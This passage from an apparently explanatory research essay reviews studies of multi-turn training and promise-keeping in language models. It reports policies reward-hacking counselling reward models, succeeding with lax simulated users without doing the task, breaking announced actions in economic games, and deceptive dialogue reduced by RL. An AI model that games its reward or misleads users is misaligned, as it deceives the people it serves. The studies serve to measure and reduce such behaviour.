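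Experiments by Wang and colleagues support the concern, but also show that training on the policy's own conversations can lower performance when the simulated user is unrealistic. They trained Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, to help a simulated student with mathematics and to edit documents with a simulated user. On mathematics, accuracy was 85.0% after training on dataset histories, 89.3% after training on the policy's own conversations, and 91.5% when those conversations used a more realistic simulated user. On editing, the score for similarity to the target text was 33.8 with dataset histories, but fell to 26.1 when the policy trained on its own conversations with the basic simulator. Wang and colleagues found that such simulators tend to accept wrong answers and poor edits, so the policy can succeed without doing the task. The more realistic simulator raised the score to 34.6, though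 it had been trained on conversations in which another language model played the user.

For promises, a developer would have to simulate the tenant and perhaps the landlord. The policy would learn habits that fail with real people if the simulated tenant never noticed a leak, or cancelled every promise as soon as the assistant asked.

### When the reward model reads the policy's own earlier replies

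Multi-turn training should also give a history-sensitive reward model more information to use. In October 2026, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* tested a version of this idea on counselling, with a reward model trained on the judgements of clinical psychologists. In single-turn training, the share of the policy's replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. One such reply is harmless, but the repetition is a fault that, like a broken promise, is visible only alongside earlier replies. A reward model that reads the conversation therefore has the information it needs to penalise the habit.

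In the multi-turn runs described earlier, the policy continued its own conversation for up to four replies, so the reward model read its earlier replies too. All the replies shared one advantage, based on their mean score. Reward hacking still occurred, as the policy's results on a separate benchmark of counselling conversations improved at first and then declined while the reward model's scores kept rising, much as in single-turn training. Some of the same habits returned, including packing several questions into one and asking questions that offer the patient a choice of options.

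The experiment doesn't show why reading the earlier replies failed to help. The psychologists may have compared replies after histories that didn't contain these habits, in which case the reward model would never have learned that a fourth identical opening is worse than the first. The averaging may also have weakened the signal, since deducting half a point from one of four replies lowers the reward by only an eighth of a point. And the reward model may have given little weight to anything before the last message, like the model that kept its preference in 81% of reversed cases.

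Training worked better when a language model also looked for habits that were spreading through the policy's replies and a judge deducted points for them. Benchmark results then stayed high in the multi-turn run. The judge made one deduction from the whole conversation for each habit, however many replies showed it, so good replies were penalized too. Spreading a penalty across all the turns therefore doesn't prevent learning, at least for faults that occur in many conversations. Broken promises are much rarer than replies that open with "Okay", so the policy would have fewer examples from which to learn which reply caused the penalty.

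Correcting the reward model in advance didn't work either. In a single-turn run, the researchers added about 15,000 comparisons targeting the known habits to the original 30,000. Accuracy on held-out comparisons rose only from 78.5% to 78.6%, and the benchmark results again rose and then fell, this time with mostly different habits. A developer who adds comparisons about promises could have the same problem. A policy that can no longer mention the tenant's limit might learn to write messages that let the landlord guess it.

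### How finished models treat commitments

Several studies measure whether finished language models keep to what they have said. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, gave nine models then at the frontier six standard games from economics. In one, each of several players has five tokens and decides how many to put into a shared pool, which grows by half and is then split equally. Players announce their contributions first and then choose in private. With three players, someone who announces five tokens but contributes none gains 2.5 tokens by breaking the promise, and each of the others loses 2.5.

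In 56.6% of scenarios across all the games, the models did not take the action they had announced. The rate ranged from 29.4% for the open model Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. Forgetting can't explain this, because the prompt stated the announcement just before asking for the choice. A language model graded the explanations in 20,428 of these cases, and by its grades most models usually showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise.

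The study is weaker evidence about the tenant's assistant than the headline figure suggests. Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements themselves, to give every model the same opportunities, so the models broke promises they hadn't chosen to make. The prompts also told the models to maximise their own payout, and each game was played once, with no later round in which they could be penalised for breaking a promise. An assistant that has made its own promise to a user, and has nothing to gain by breaking it, might behave quite differently.

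*Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests consistency over longer conversations. Its benchmark, NCP-Bench, turns 100 film plots into interactive stories. One model narrates while another plays a character who tries to skip ahead or contradict the plot. After every reply, an automatic checker compares the narration with a record of established facts and a list of fixed plot rules, such as that an alliance must form before a betrayal. The first confirmed conflict ends the story.

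GPT-5.2, the best of six models, completed 20 turns without a conflict in 42 of the 100 stories. Contradicted facts were the most common failure, and 24% of GPT-5.2's stories and 54% of Kimi-K2.5's broke a plot rule. When Ma and colleagues gave the smaller GPT-4o-mini a cooperative player, its average story lasted 46 turns instead of 22, but 81 of the 100 still ended in a conflict. When they added a system that organises the model's memory, broken plot rules fell from 26% of stories to 4%, but replies that ignored the player's action rose from 13% to 38%. Some of the broken rules were evidently failures of memory, which a better record can fix. But these "commitments" are a story's rules and facts, and nobody in the story can release the narrator from them.

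*TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models do worse later in a conversation. It takes a request that makes sense on its own and puts it at the end of a related conversation of up to eight user turns. A judge then compares the model's reply there with its reply to the same request alone. A win rate of 50% would mean the earlier turns made no difference. GPT-5 Chat scored 40.2%, GPT-5.2 47.6%, and the open model Olmo 3.1 32B 34.0%. Only one of ten models, Qwen 3 8B, did better with the conversation than without it.

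The final request never depends on the conversation history, so the test measures whether that history gets in the way. An assistant could score 50% and still forget every promise. Another model wrote the earlier assistant turns, so the tested models were continuing conversations they might not have produced. The test therefore also has the mismatch that Gao and colleagues describe.

Graf and colleagues vary the training data. Adding 10,000 synthetic multi-turn conversations to the preference data for a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, less than 5% of the total, raised its win rate from 35.0% to 41.2%. Adding 20,000 raised it to 44.2%. These models learned directly from the preferred and rejected replies, without a separate reward model, so the gain shows that the data matter but not how they would have affected a reward model.

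None of the three studies varies the reward, so they can't identify the part of training responsible for these failures. If a trained language model breaks a promise, the reward model may have ignored the promise, or it may have penalised the breach on histories too unlike the language model's own. The language model might also lose track of the conversation for reasons unrelated to the reward. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to train two copies of the same starting model identically, except that one copy's reward model passes the history edit test and the other's reads only the last exchange. They would then have to count the promises each copy makes as well as those it breaks.

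### Rewards that check earlier turns

Two studies come closer because they train models with a reward for consistency or honesty over a conversation. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trained models to play a patient, a student or a chat partner. A language model judged each line as the conversation went on, and its verdict was the reward for that turn. In one version of the reward, a line scores 1 if it agrees with every earlier line by the same speaker and 0 if it contradicts any of them. Training reduced inconsistency by more than 55%.

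*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward that depends on what the listener comes to believe. In one scenario, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house. After each of the seller's messages, a language model estimates the buyer's beliefs about the house, and the paper measures deception by how far those beliefs are from the truth. This measure can detect several misleading hints even when none of them contains a false statement. Training to reduce it resulted in 77.6% less deception than in other instruction-tuned models.

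Penalties that depend on earlier turns can therefore change how a policy behaves over a whole conversation. In both studies, though, the reward came from a judge that was asked a specific question about consistency or belief, whereas a reward model trained on general preferences has to infer that these matter. Neither study isolates the effect of the history, because neither reports the same training with a reward that ignored it.

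Using the consistency reward for promises would bring back the problems with release and avoidance. The judge compares two lines by the same speaker, so if the tenant allows the assistant to mention the limit and it then does, the judge is given the promise and the disclosure but not her permission. The reward would also give a perfect score to an assistant that never committed to anything.
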